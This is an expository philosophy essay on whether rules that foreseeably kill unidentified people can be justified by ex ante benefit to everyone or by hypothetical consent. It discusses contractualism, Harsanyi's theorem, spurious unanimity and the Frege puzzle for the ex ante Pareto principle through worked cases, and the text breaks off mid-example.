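# Justifying rules that foreseeably kill: benefit to everyone beforehand and hypothetical consent

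## The argument and the terms it needs

Some rules are almost certain to kill people whom nobody can name in advance. A government that permits driving, or approves a vaccine with rare fatal side effects, knows that some people will die who would have lived without its decision. One argument for justifying such a rule to the people who die under it appeals to benefit beforehand: when the government adopted the rule, everyone's chances improved, including theirs. Another appeals to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions.

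An invented case shows how the two answers work. A city of one million people drinks from a river, and an infection in the water gives each resident a 30-in-a-million risk of dying this year. The council can add a disinfectant that cuts this risk to 15 in a million. But the disinfectant causes a fatal reaction in 5 people in a million, and no test can identify them. Each resident's total risk with the disinfectant is therefore 20 in a million. Suppose the disinfectant costs nothing and has no other effects, and each resident's chance of a reaction is independent of whether others have one.

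The disinfectant cuts every resident's risk of death by a third, but it will kill five people on average, and the chance that it kills nobody is under one percent. Each person it kills would almost certainly have lived without it, because everyone's risk without the treatment was only 30 in a million. This is true of Ruth, who dies of the reaction. The councillors know all this when they vote, but they don't know that Ruth will be one of the victims.

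### Interest, agreement and the number of deaths

The councillors could tell Ruth's family that the disinfectant was in her interest when they voted for it, and that she would have agreed to it. Both claims look true here, so they are easy to confuse, but they rest on different facts. The first depends on the risks and on what is good for her, while the second depends on her values, her attitude to risk and what she would have known when answering.

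Suppose that Ruth's religion forbids chemically treated water. Disinfecting the water still raises her chance of surviving the year, but she would have refused it. Attitudes to risk can also lead people to refuse a rule that benefits them beforehand. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023) describes a view, now common among decision theorists, on which rational people may be more or less cautious and so choose differently even when they agree on the value of every outcome. If Ruth cares only about surviving, caution makes no difference to her case, because the disinfectant simply makes the one bad outcome less likely. Caution matters when a rule replaces a certain, moderate loss with a small chance of a terrible one.

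Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, devised a case of that kind, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out with numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is a choice of three:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
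- Vaccine 3 restores 999,000 children to full health and does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

If full health is worth 10, life with the paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has the higher expected value for each child considered alone. A cautious parent might still ask for Vaccine 1, and on the view Thoma describes, that parent is not necessarily irrational.

A person or their guardian can also agree to something that is not in that person's interest. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can treat two boys, Adam and Bill, before they go blind. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight. Teresa knows that the other would give Adam excellent sight and leave Bill's severely impaired. Bill's guardian does not know this, believes the second medicine is a fair gamble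 between those two results, and would therefore agree to it. Teresa cannot justify her choice to Bill by citing agreement based on ignorance.

The gap between what is in a person's interest and what she would agree to depends partly on definitions. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve measure a person's utility by what an ideally rational chooser would prefer for that person's sake, after deliberating calmly and considering only self-interest. If the person who hypothetically consents is equally rational and self-interested, and has the same information, then by definition she agrees to whatever is in her interest. Interest and agreement differ again once the imagined person has the real Ruth's religion or fears.

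Neither defence is the same as saying that fewer people die. Vaccine 1 kills nobody and Vaccine 2 kills about a thousand children, yet each child has the better prospect under Vaccine 2. Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths, but Vaccine 3 is not a good bet for any of the thousand named children. A count of deaths doesn't show who bore the risk, and some groups can be more exposed than others. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses how this creates a conflict in public health, where saving the greater number and saving those most at risk can require different policies.

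### Prospects and the ex ante Pareto principle

A person's *prospect* under a rule consists of the possible outcomes the rule gives that person, each with its probability. Ruth's prospect with the disinfectant is a 999,980-in-a-million chance of surviving the year and a 20-in-a-million chance of dying. The *expected utility* of a prospect is its value, which one finds by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the sums for Ruth are:

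- without the disinfectant: 0.99997 × 1 + 0.00003 × 0 = 0.99997
- with the disinfectant: 0.99998 × 1 + 0.00002 × 0 = 0.99998

The difference is tiny, but it is in the same direction for all one million residents. The same arithmetic gives each child 8 under Vaccine 1 and 9.99 under Vaccine 2.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* defines a person's prospects as the welfare that the decision-maker should expect for that person, given the evidence at hand. The probabilities therefore depend on the decision-maker's evidence. Something about Ruth's body may already have meant that the disinfectant would kill her, but her prospect was still good because nobody had evidence that distinguished her from the others.

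Judging a rule *ex ante* means judging it by what people could expect before the outcome is known. Judging it *ex post* means judging it by the outcomes people end up with, including outcomes that one can foresee without knowing whom they will affect. Fried explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the difference lies in what is known rather than when the judgement is made, since the ex post view gives each imagined person knowledge of how things will turn out for them. A councillor can take that view before the vote by reasoning that somebody will be in Ruth's position and asking what that person could say.

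The *ex ante Pareto principle*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires choosing an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than every other option does. In the city, where there are only two options, the principle requires the disinfectant. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* uses a stronger version, which also rules out a policy when some alternative is at least as good for each person and better for at least one. The *everyone-benefits standard* tests whether a single rule improves the prospects of every person it affects, compared with a named alternative.

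Officials have reasoned this way about real deaths. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who report the case, point out that the decision also meant more early deaths among women with undiagnosed cancer. They think the ex ante Pareto principle goes wrong in some cases where improving the average prospect harms the people who end up worst off.

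### Aggregation and Scanlon's contractualism

*Aggregation* means adding up the gains and losses of different people, so that many small gains can outweigh one large loss. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, aggregate without limit. Rüger gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing some number of other people a mild headache. For a utilitarian, enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life. Many people find that incredible, and the best-known theory built to avoid it is contractualism.

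*Contractualism*, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, we test a proposed principle by looking at it from the position of each person who would live under it. Anyone the principle burdens has a *complaint*, which is a reason to reject the principle based on what it does to that person. The burden may be an injury or the way the principle treats someone, as when it assigns burdens by race.

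A complaint against a principle is not enough to reject it reasonably if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else. Scanlon's original version compares complaints one person at a time and does not allow them to be added together. Ann's complaint against being left to die is therefore compared with each person's headache separately, and it is always the stronger complaint.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that justification depends entirely on what people would agree to. On his view, principles are justified by the reasons individuals have to accept or reject them, not by any actual or hypothetical agreement. Fried likewise distinguishes consent-based theories, which require everyone's hypothetical agreement, from justification-based theories such as Scanlon's. John Rawls's theory of justice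 is the famous example of an imagined agreement. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they were in it.

Scanlon also gives a reason to be cautious about moving from one person's choice to a rule for everyone. A principle might let people demand an organ from anyone who would benefit less from keeping it. One person might have good reason to give up secure possession of their own organs in return for that entitlement, while another might have equally good reason to refuse. So a reason that is sufficient when I choose for myself may be insufficient when I legislate for everyone, because the legislation takes the choice away from people who could reasonably have chosen differently.

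Scanlon has also changed his mind about numbers, and now calls his earlier bar on aggregation a mistake. When a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, the single stranger must take all five opposing reasons into account. One of these counterbalances the stranger's own reason to be saved, and the other four remain. But lesser burdens spread over many people still cannot combine into a ground for rejecting a principle, since no single person bears them all. Some reasons also have no place in the decision. For example, the enjoyment of any number of television viewers does not count against rescuing a technician from severe pain. This view allows more aggregation than the one most of the literature on risk discusses, but it is still far from adding up utilities.

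### Why opponents of aggregation like benefit beforehand

The obvious argument for the disinfectant is that twenty deaths are better than thirty. Someone who refuses to add up different people's losses cannot simply say that. Ruth, whom the disinfectant kills, has a complaint against using it, and a resident whom the infection would otherwise have killed has an equally strong complaint against leaving the water untreated, so comparing their complaints one by one favors neither option.

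Driving is an even harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, a pedestrian who dies in an accident that is nobody's fault. His complaint against permitting driving is that he dies, while other people's complaint against a ban is only that they would lose a convenience. If his complaint counts in full, it seems to defeat any principle that permits driving, and the same reasoning would rule out nearly every useful activity that carries a risk of death.

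Benefit beforehand offers a way to justify choosing Vaccine 2 without weighing one child's death against another child's leg, or, in the words of Frick's subtitle, to "count the numbers without aggregating". Frick's argument, as Rüger reconstructs it, begins with one child. If Ann were the only child with the virus, a doctor who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2, because its expected value for her is 9.99 against 8. Each of the million children faces the same odds as Ann, so the same reasoning applies to each of them. Afterwards the doctor can tell every surviving child, and the parents of any child who died, "we did what was in your own best interest". The doctor weighed each child's risk of death against that same child's chance of full health, and people often make trades of that sort within their own lives.

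Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it, and Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, notes that contractualists remain divided over how to count risk. Part of the worry is that the argument leads to aggregation. When everyone has the same prospect, the rule that is best for each person also has the highest expected total, and Fried concludes that contractualists who reason ex ante mostly reach the aggregative answer by different reasoning. A defender can fairly reply that the reasoning matters, and that the answers differ when people's prospects do.

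A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes the reply harder to defend. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, summarise it as showing that anyone who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle and ranks risky options for society by expected utility must rank them by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities, which is aggregation. An opponent of aggregation who wants to keep the principle must therefore either stop ranking society's options by expected utility or apply the principle only in some cases.

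### The order of the judgement

To judge the disinfectant, we first compare each resident's prospects under it with their prospects under a named alternative, because "better off" means nothing without a comparison. Prospects change with information, so we next settle which facts about the eventual victims may stay unknown. A council that had a cheap test for the fatal reaction and didn't use it could hardly plead ignorance to Ruth's family. We can then hear the objections of the people the rule harms and ask how far the odds they faced beforehand answer them. Hypothetical consent comes after this, when we know what Ruth would have been agreeing to and what she would have known. Next, we check whether any group bears risks that outweigh its benefits and, if so, try to repair the rule by protecting or compensating that group. Finally, we examine how the deaths come about, since it may matter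 morally whether the council poisons Ruth or fails to save her.

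## Compare the rule with a named alternative, person by person

The claim that everyone benefits from the disinfectant depends on comparing it with leaving the river untreated. The council may have other options, and the claim is false when the disinfectant is compared with some of them. Suppose the city already has a rule that residents must boil their drinking water. Many forget, so the rule only lowers each resident's yearly risk of death from 30 in a million to 24. Suppose too that the council could filter the disinfected water through charcoal, which would remove most of the chemical before anyone drank it.

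| What the council does | Deaths from infection, per million | Deaths from the reaction, per million | Each resident's total risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Keeps the boiling rule | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Disinfects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Disinfects and filters | 15 | 1 | 16 |

Disinfecting lowers each person's risk of death by 10 in a million compared with doing nothing and by 4 in a million compared with the boiling rule, but the risk is still 4 in a million higher than with disinfecting and filtering. If a councillor tells Ruth's family that the disinfectant was in her interest, the family can fairly ask what the council compared it with, because the filter would have prevented, on average, four out of five deaths like hers.

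Doing nothing is usually the easiest alternative for a rule to improve on, but the comparison is still worth making because a rule that leaves someone worse off than no rule at all needs some other defence. When doing nothing would be disastrous, almost any rule passes this test. In Frick's vaccination case, the virus kills every child if nobody acts, so even a vaccine that saved one child in ten at random would improve each child's prospects.

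Officials often use the present rule as the alternative, since they are deciding whether to change it. This comparison protects whoever benefits from the present rule. If the law now lets a tannery empty its waste into the river, a ban makes the owner worse off, so it fails the everyone-benefits standard no matter how many residents it would save.

The most demanding test compares a rule with the best available alternative. The ex ante Pareto principle already includes this comparison, because it applies only when an option is better for each person than every other option. Each alternative must be assessed together with whatever is given up to fund it. If the council had to close a clinic to pay for the filter, and the closure added 6 in a million to everyone's risk, filtering would leave each resident with a risk of 22 in a million, and plain disinfecting would be the best option after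 all.

Sometimes no option is best for everyone. Suppose the council can afford one new treatment plant, on the north bank or the south bank, and the water picks up some infection as it crosses the city. A northern plant would leave northerners with a risk of 10 in a million and southerners with 20, and a southern plant would reverse those risks. Either plant is better for every resident than an untreated river, so both meet the everyone-benefits standard. Neither that standard nor the ex ante Pareto principle ranks one plant above the other. The choice is *competitive ex ante*, meaning that improving some people's prospects worsens the prospects of others. The council can tell a southerner that the northern plant was better for her than nothing, but not that it was the best the council could have done for her.

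Anyone who claims that a rule benefits everyone should therefore name the alternative they are comparing it with. The alternative that matters most to Ruth's family is the best one the council could actually have chosen. A favorable comparison with a worse alternative shows only that the council did not make Ruth's prospects worse.

### Rules that come as a package

A rule that worsens some people's prospects on its own can still belong to a set of rules that improves them. We can set the filter aside and assume that lorries can bring the disinfectant to the waterworks only along River Street, where their traffic adds 2 in a million to each resident's yearly risk. Opening the street to lorries fails the everyone-benefits standard by itself, because it raises residents' risk from 30 to 32 in a million. With the disinfectant included, their risk falls from 30 to 22, so they gain 8 from the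 package.

Some bundling of this kind is unavoidable, because almost any rule looks bad to somebody if we judge small enough parts of it separately. A red light does nothing for the driver waiting at it, but that driver gains from the whole system of lights, including the ones that stop other people.

But River Street's gain of 8 in a million also leaves room for abuse. Suppose the council lets a contractor burn rubbish there, which raises each resident's risk by 3 in a million, to 25. The council could still say that the package as a whole benefits residents, because 25 is below 30, even though the burning does nothing for them and the council could have the disinfectant without it. Comparing the package with the same package minus the suspect rule, here 25 with 22, shows that the burning only adds risk. The lorry rule survives that comparison as long as removing it would remove the disinfectant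 too, but it fails if a ring road through empty fields would serve the lorries equally well.

The gains must also reach the people who bear the burden. If River Street drank from its own clean well, its residents would get the lorries without any benefit, and better water for everyone else would not justify the lorries to them. And the gains must come from rules the council actually adopts, so a promised clinic that never gets its funding does not offset any of the burden.

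Without these limits, bundling would excuse any rule, because it would repeat the comparison with no rule on a larger scale. Nearly everyone has better prospects under all of a country's laws than under none, so an official could add any harmful rule to the bundle and report that everyone still benefits.

### From one child to a million

Frick's case of the million children, Mass Vaccination, avoids most of these difficulties and is the most favorable case for justifying a rule by its benefit to everyone beforehand. Vaccine 1 leaves every child without the use of a leg. Vaccine 2 leaves each child with a 0.1 percent risk of death, and each child's result is independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 does not work for 1,000 children whom the doctors can already name.

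The argument from the single person concerns the choice between vaccines 1 and 2. If Ann is the only patient, a doctor who cares only about her chooses vaccine 2, which Rüger puts at 9.99, against 8 for vaccine 1. Adding Bob, who has the same virus, changes neither Ann's chance of surviving nor what survival is worth to her, so the doctor still has the same reason to give her vaccine 2, and an identical reason to give it to Bob. The same holds however many children we add, so if we chose separately for each of a million children, we would choose vaccine 2 every time. Producing vaccine 2 for everybody amounts to making all those choices at once, and Frick concludes that we can justify it to every child.

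The chance that at least one child dies rises with the number of children. With Ann alone, the overwhelmingly likely result is that nobody dies. With a million children, about 1,000 will die, and the odds against all million surviving are a number with more than 400 digits. This makes no difference in Frick's argument, because no child's own prospects get any worse. Whether the near-certainty of deaths gives the children who die a complaint is a separate question.

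Setting the three vaccines side by side shows how far this reasoning differs from adding up benefits:

| | Expected utility for each of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 would fail | Expected utility for each of the other 999,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 0 | 10 | 9,990,000 |

When vaccines 1 and 2 are the only options, the ex ante Pareto principle requires vaccine 2. Once vaccine 3 is available, no option is best for everyone. Vaccine 3 is better than vaccine 2 for 999,000 children, by 0.01 each, and worse for the other 1,000, by 9.99 each. The gains and losses both total 9,990, so adding up utilities gives no reason to prefer either vaccine. Frick still prefers vaccine 2. Under it, the strongest complaint anyone has beforehand is about a 0.1 percent risk of death, while under vaccine 3 a thousand children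 can complain of certain death. His preference depends on the doctors' knowing which children vaccine 3 would fail.

Frick also ranks vaccine 1 above vaccine 3. Rüger accepts the ranking but thinks Frick has overlooked how much a complaint depends on the alternative. Under vaccine 1, a child whom vaccine 3 fails would have had a paralysed leg. That child therefore loses a life worth 8, not the life in full health, worth 10, that Frick's description suggests. The loss is still much greater than the 2 that each of the other children would give up under vaccine 1.

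The step from Ann to all the children also requires their risks to be alike. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* is about routine activities, whereas Frick writes about large, one-off programmes. The paper argues that its cases do not break down into single-person gambles that each carry the same risk. Road traffic seems to be an example. A cyclist, a lorry driver and someone who rarely leaves the house run different risks and get different benefits, so the best choice for one is not automatically the best for the others.

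### What the ex ante Pareto principle commits one to

A supporter of the principle has to accept far more than 1,000 deaths. With Rüger's utilities, vaccine 2 has a higher expected utility than vaccine 1 until its risk of death reaches 20 percent, when its expected utility falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. At 19 percent the principle still requires vaccine 2, and about 190,000 children would die so that the rest could keep the use of both legs. Someone might object that 8 is too low a value for life with a paralysed leg. If the value is 9.9, the limit falls to a risk of 1 percent, or about 10,000 deaths. As long as a paralysed leg makes a child's life any worse, the principle will require vaccine 2 at some nonzero risk of death.

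More surprisingly, anyone who also ranks society's options by expected utility must, by Harsanyi's theorem, rank them by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, state the theorem for individuals whose own preferences also follow expected utility.

The vaccine example shows why the sum follows. Suppose there are many versions of vaccine 3, each certain to fail a different thousand children, and a machine picks one at random, so that every child has a 0.1 percent chance of being among the thousand. Before the machine picks, each child's expected utility is 9.99, compared with 8 under vaccine 1, so the ex ante Pareto principle ranks the draw above vaccine 1. If society's ranking follows expected utility, the value of the draw is the average value of the versions it might pick. Those versions are equally good if no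 child counts for more than another. Each version is therefore exactly as good as the draw and better than vaccine 1, even though choosing it means letting 1,000 identified children die to save other children's legs.

The general proof is similar. If two options give every person the same expected utility, society must be indifferent between them, so the social value of an option can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Individual and social values both average over the possible results of a lottery, so this dependence must be linear. For *n* people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the social value is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, plus a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights w₁ to wₙ. Making them equal requires the further assumptions that everybody counts the same and that the utilities are on a common scale.

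Frick ranks vaccine 2 above vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 above vaccine 3. These rankings do not fit an equally weighted sum, so he has to deny one of the conditions. A defender of benefit beforehand can hardly weaken the Pareto principle, because the whole defence depends on it. The remaining option is to stop requiring society's ranking to follow expected utility, as the economist Peter Diamond proposed in 1967. A fair draw can then be better than any of its possible results. The drawback is that the judgement on a vaccine changes as soon as the machine has picked, although the vaccine and the number of deaths stay the same.

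In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James defends the ex ante view against the worry that letting probabilities into contractualism leads to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He lets complaints depend on expected outcomes but keeps the contractualist requirement that a reason for rejecting a principle must be a single person's reason. This requirement keeps the two views distinct. When a rule improves everyone's prospects, nobody has a strong complaint, and both views favor the rule. When it improves most people's prospects by ruining those of a few, each of the few has a strong complaint, and other people's small gains do not combine to outweigh it. Replacing vaccine 1 with vaccine 3 would raise total expected utility by 1,990,000, but a thousand children would still have decisive reason to reject the change.

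Fried doubts that James's answer differs much from choosing the principles that are best in total. She assumes that people's caution and altruism stay within a plausible range, that their preferences are normally distributed and that good and bad risks fall evenly. Under those conditions, the principles that give any one person the best expectations are roughly those that are best in total. She grants that the conditions sometimes fail, but thinks these cases are exceptions with bodily harm, because we usually don't know who differs from the average or can't act on the knowledge systematically. So the value of James's answer depends on how often we do know. With air pollution, at least, we often know that people who live beside a busy road breathe more of it than others.

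### How much risk people will accept

Harsanyi's theorem uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which reflect the gambles a person would accept. Putting life with a paralysed leg at 8, between death at 0 and full health at 10, means that the person would be indifferent between living with it and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. Few parents would take that gamble for a child. A parent who would accept at most a 1 percent risk of death to avoid the paralysed leg puts it at 9.9, and vaccine 2 is still better. But a parent who would accept at most a 1 in 2,000 risk puts it at 9.995, and on that figure vaccine 1 is better.

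If even one such parent's attitude is the right guide to what is good for their child, vaccine 2 no longer improves every child's prospects compared with vaccine 1. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, turns this into a general objection. People differ in their attitudes to risk, and some could reasonably reject the level of risk that an ex ante contractualist would permit. Scharding proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it.

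Suppose nine in ten parents would accept a 1 percent risk of death to save their child's leg, and the rest would accept only a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average is about 0.9 percent, so Scharding's approach would seem to permit vaccine 2, with its risk of 0.1 percent. Yet 100,000 children have a parent who would have chosen vaccine 1. An official who averages cannot tell each of those parents that vaccine 2 was best for their child by the parent's own standard, though averaging may be a sensible way to settle the disagreement when everyone must have the same vaccine. The disinfectant avoids this problem because caution gives nobody a reason to refuse it.

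An official might reply that a paralysed leg is just as bad for a cautious person as for a bold one, so attitudes to risk should not affect how we measure anyone's interests. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this reply conflicts with other assumptions about how good a prospect is for someone. Suppose two patients, Cora and Dan, rank health, paralysis and death in the same order but differ in caution, so that vaccine 1 is the better prospect for Cora and vaccine 2 is the better prospect for Dan. If, as the official holds, their attitudes to risk are irrelevant once the outcome is certain, then Cora with a paralysed leg is exactly as well off as Dan with one, and the same goes for full health and for death. If we also assume that two people have equally good prospects when they would be equally well off however things turn out, then each vaccine is as good for Cora as for Dan. But vaccine 1 is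 better than vaccine 2 for Cora and worse for Dan, and no consistent ranking can contain all of these judgements.

The official has to give something up. One option is to ignore Cora's caution even when she faces a risk, which overrules her about her own gamble. Another is to let her caution affect how well off she is judged to be when there is no risk. The third is to replace each risky prospect with the certain outcome that the person considers equally good, and to compare those outcomes. Cora's prospect can then rank below Dan's even though hers gives the better outcome in every possible case, a result Fleurbaey and Zuber call bizarre. None of these positions is absurd, but vaccine 2 could improve everyone's prospects under one and not under another.

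### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even when everyone wants a rule, some people may not stand to gain from it. Mongin (2005), in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree, and they all want it. Some expect it to bring so many goods and visitors that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome that. The others expect only a little traffic, which will make the old way of life slightly more comfortable.

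An invented example shows the problem. Suppose everyone values having no bridge at 0. The modernisers value the flood at +10 and the trickle, which would prolong a life they dislike, at −10. The traditionalists value the flood at −10 and the trickle at +10. If the modernisers think the flood 80 percent likely and the traditionalists think it 20 percent likely, each group expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. But the flood cannot be both likely and unlikely on the same evidence. At any single probability, one group's expected gain is the other's expected loss, so no single estimate has both groups benefiting, even though both favour the bridge.

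Mongin concludes that the organisation should not rest its case for the bridge on this agreement, because the citizens agree for opposite reasons. Such cases are not rare. In the standard theory of subjective expected utility, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and differ at all in their probabilities, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. Harsanyi's result also requires people to share the same probabilities. Mongin reports that, under certain technical conditions, if people differ in both beliefs and values, an observer who follows expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must either adopt one person's probabilities or values wholesale or reach a contradiction.

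The council can avoid the spurious agreement between modernisers and traditionalists by applying one set of probabilities to everybody, as it does when it estimates the residents' prospects from its own evidence. Mongin thinks that spurious agreement can arise even without uncertainty. In another version of his story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old traditions and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the end of the traditions but dislike the comfort, because they think comfortable people make political demands. Sentimentalists welcome the comfort but regret losing the traditions. Both groups favour the bridge because each cares more about the effect it likes, but Mongin denies that their agreement settles whether to build it.

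This second version does less damage to the claim that everyone benefits. Mongin criticizes a principle about preferences, which he distinguishes from the welfare principle that we should choose what makes all members of society better off. He thinks the welfare principle is open to dispute but deserves serious consideration. If the cynics and the sentimentalists would both be better off with the bridge, they benefit even though they want it for opposite reasons. The problem arises when an official treats their agreement as proof that they benefit.

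People can also hold the same belief, each for a good reason, and all be wrong. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour to themselves. Each then tells an observer whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Anyone who drew white assumes the other person drew black, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. A council could be misled in a similar way if it polled residents who had each seen one bad reaction to the disinfectant and taken it for a fluke. They would all say the water was safe, and the council would have to ask for their reasons to learn that it was unsafe.

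## Decide what may stay unknown about who will be harmed

The council put Ruth's risk from the disinfected water at 20 in a million because it knew nothing that set her apart from her neighbours. Suppose the disinfectant kills everyone with a certain gene and no one else, and Ruth has the gene. Her risk is 20 in a million when she is described only as "Ruth", but 100% when she is described as "a resident with the gene". Before the council can claim that the disinfectant improves everyone's prospects, it has to decide how to describe the residents and how much it ought to know about them.

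### One dose and two patients

Mahtani (2017) argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* that the principle gives inconsistent results, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to them. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* develops the argument with a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Both have the same acute illness, and Penelope has a single dose of the medicine that cures it. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but thinks Alice is equally likely to be Ms Smith or Ms Jones. A full dose is worth 10 to whoever gets it, half a dose 4 and no dose 0.

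| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith, the first to arrive | Ms Jones, the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the whole dose to the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alice has an even chance of being Ms Smith, so if the first arrival gets the whole dose, Alice's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so is Belinda's. If we identify the patients by first name, both have a higher expected utility than if Penelope splits the dose, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires her not to split it. If we identify them by order of arrival, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing, so the principle doesn't apply. The patients, the medicine and Penelope's evidence are the same in both calculations.

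The logician Gottlob Frege noticed the underlying problem with names. The ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Someone who didn't know they were the same planet could rationally believe something about Hesperus and doubt it about Phosphorus. Penelope's probabilities also depend on which name is used, since she is sure that Ms Smith came first but unsure whether Alice did.

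It is hard to justify ignoring some descriptions because they are artificial. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa, and we use "the F" to mean Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails. Nobody would normally worry about the F's prospects. But someone who has looked under the sofa could show us photographs of the F and tell us the F's nickname, until we knew more about the F than about Chris or Dom. If we then started to care about the F's prospects, we would be favouring people we happen to know a lot about, when the principle was supposed to cover everybody. Choosing one set of descriptions to favour would also be a moral choice, and a contestable one.

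Mahtani therefore counts a set of descriptions as admissible if each person falls under exactly one of them and the decision-maker knows this. That leaves two ways to repair the principle. We could say that an option benefits everyone if it does so under at least one admissible set, or only if it does so under all of them.

Requiring a benefit under only one set of descriptions turns the principle into utilitarianism. Suppose one policy gives one person 6, another 2 and four others 1 each, while a second policy gives all six people 1.9. The second is much better for four of the six. But if somebody has rolled a die out of sight, we can invent six descriptions, each of which has a one-in-six chance of referring to each person. Under each description, the first policy is worth (6 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 2, which is more than 1.9, so it counts as benefiting everyone. The same method works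 for almost any policy with the higher total.

Requiring the benefit under every admissible set preserves the concern for each person separately, but the principle then doesn't apply in most cases. It doesn't settle what Penelope should do. Even a choice that affects only one person can fall outside it. Suppose Neil has 15 whatever we do, and we can give Martha either a certain 4 or an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is worth 4.5 to Martha and doesn't affect Neil. But someone could be described as "Neil if Martha would win, and Martha if she would lose". The gamble is worth 7.5 to the person under that description, and the safe option is worth 9.5. The repaired principle still applies when everyone is certain to share the same fate, which is not true of most rules that kill a few people.

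Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this repair blocks even a fair lottery. If half a dose does almost no good, Alice and Belinda would both rather toss a coin for the whole dose than split it. But we can also call whoever loses the toss "Ms Unlucky", and Ms Unlucky would have been slightly better off with half a dose. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, accepts that the repaired principle settles fewer cases than we might expect, but answers that we can't go back to the old version because it is incoherent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) reply that a better solution leaves the principle intact, and that the puzzle would do limited damage to ethics and welfare economics even if it were unsolved.

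Even vaccine 2 in Frick's Mass Vaccination case would fail under Bovens's device, because we could describe the children by how the vaccine will turn out for them. Anyone who wants to defend real rules by their benefit to everyone beforehand needs a position between the two repairs, and so has to say which descriptions matter.

### The vaccine with the lost names

Rüger thinks it should never matter whether the doctors can name the children who will be harmed. Frick rejects vaccine 3 because the doctors can name the 1,000 children it will fail. In Rüger's version, the doctors have tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine will fail, but their computer system broke down before anyone saw the results. As far as the doctors know, each child has a 99.9 percent chance of full health. The vaccine is therefore worth 9.99 to every child, against 8 for the vaccine that paralyses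 a leg, so it passes the ex ante Pareto test. If a technician restores the database, the vaccine is worth nothing to 1,000 named children and fails the test, even though the same children would die in either case.

To show how odd this is, Rüger adds another vaccine of the same kind, which would fail a different thousand unknown children. The doctors have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so they pick one at random. Then they recover the names of the children it would fail. Rüger thinks they clearly shouldn't switch to the other vaccine, since that would rescue one group of a thousand at the expense of another only because the first group's names came to light. That conclusion is hard to defend on a view that gives strong complaints only to children whose names are known.

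In Rüger's other case, a villain has locked 26 hostages, named from Ann to Zeta, in glass boxes. Twenty-five of the boxes are made of extra-heavy glass and the last of ordinary glass. The villain makes you choose whether he fires at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the glass will stop the bullets but the splinters will permanently disfigure the hostages. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

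If you can see Zeta in the last box, a contractualist must tell you to protect her. Her life is at stake, and each of the others stands to lose only half a point. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. The expected utilities for each hostage are then:

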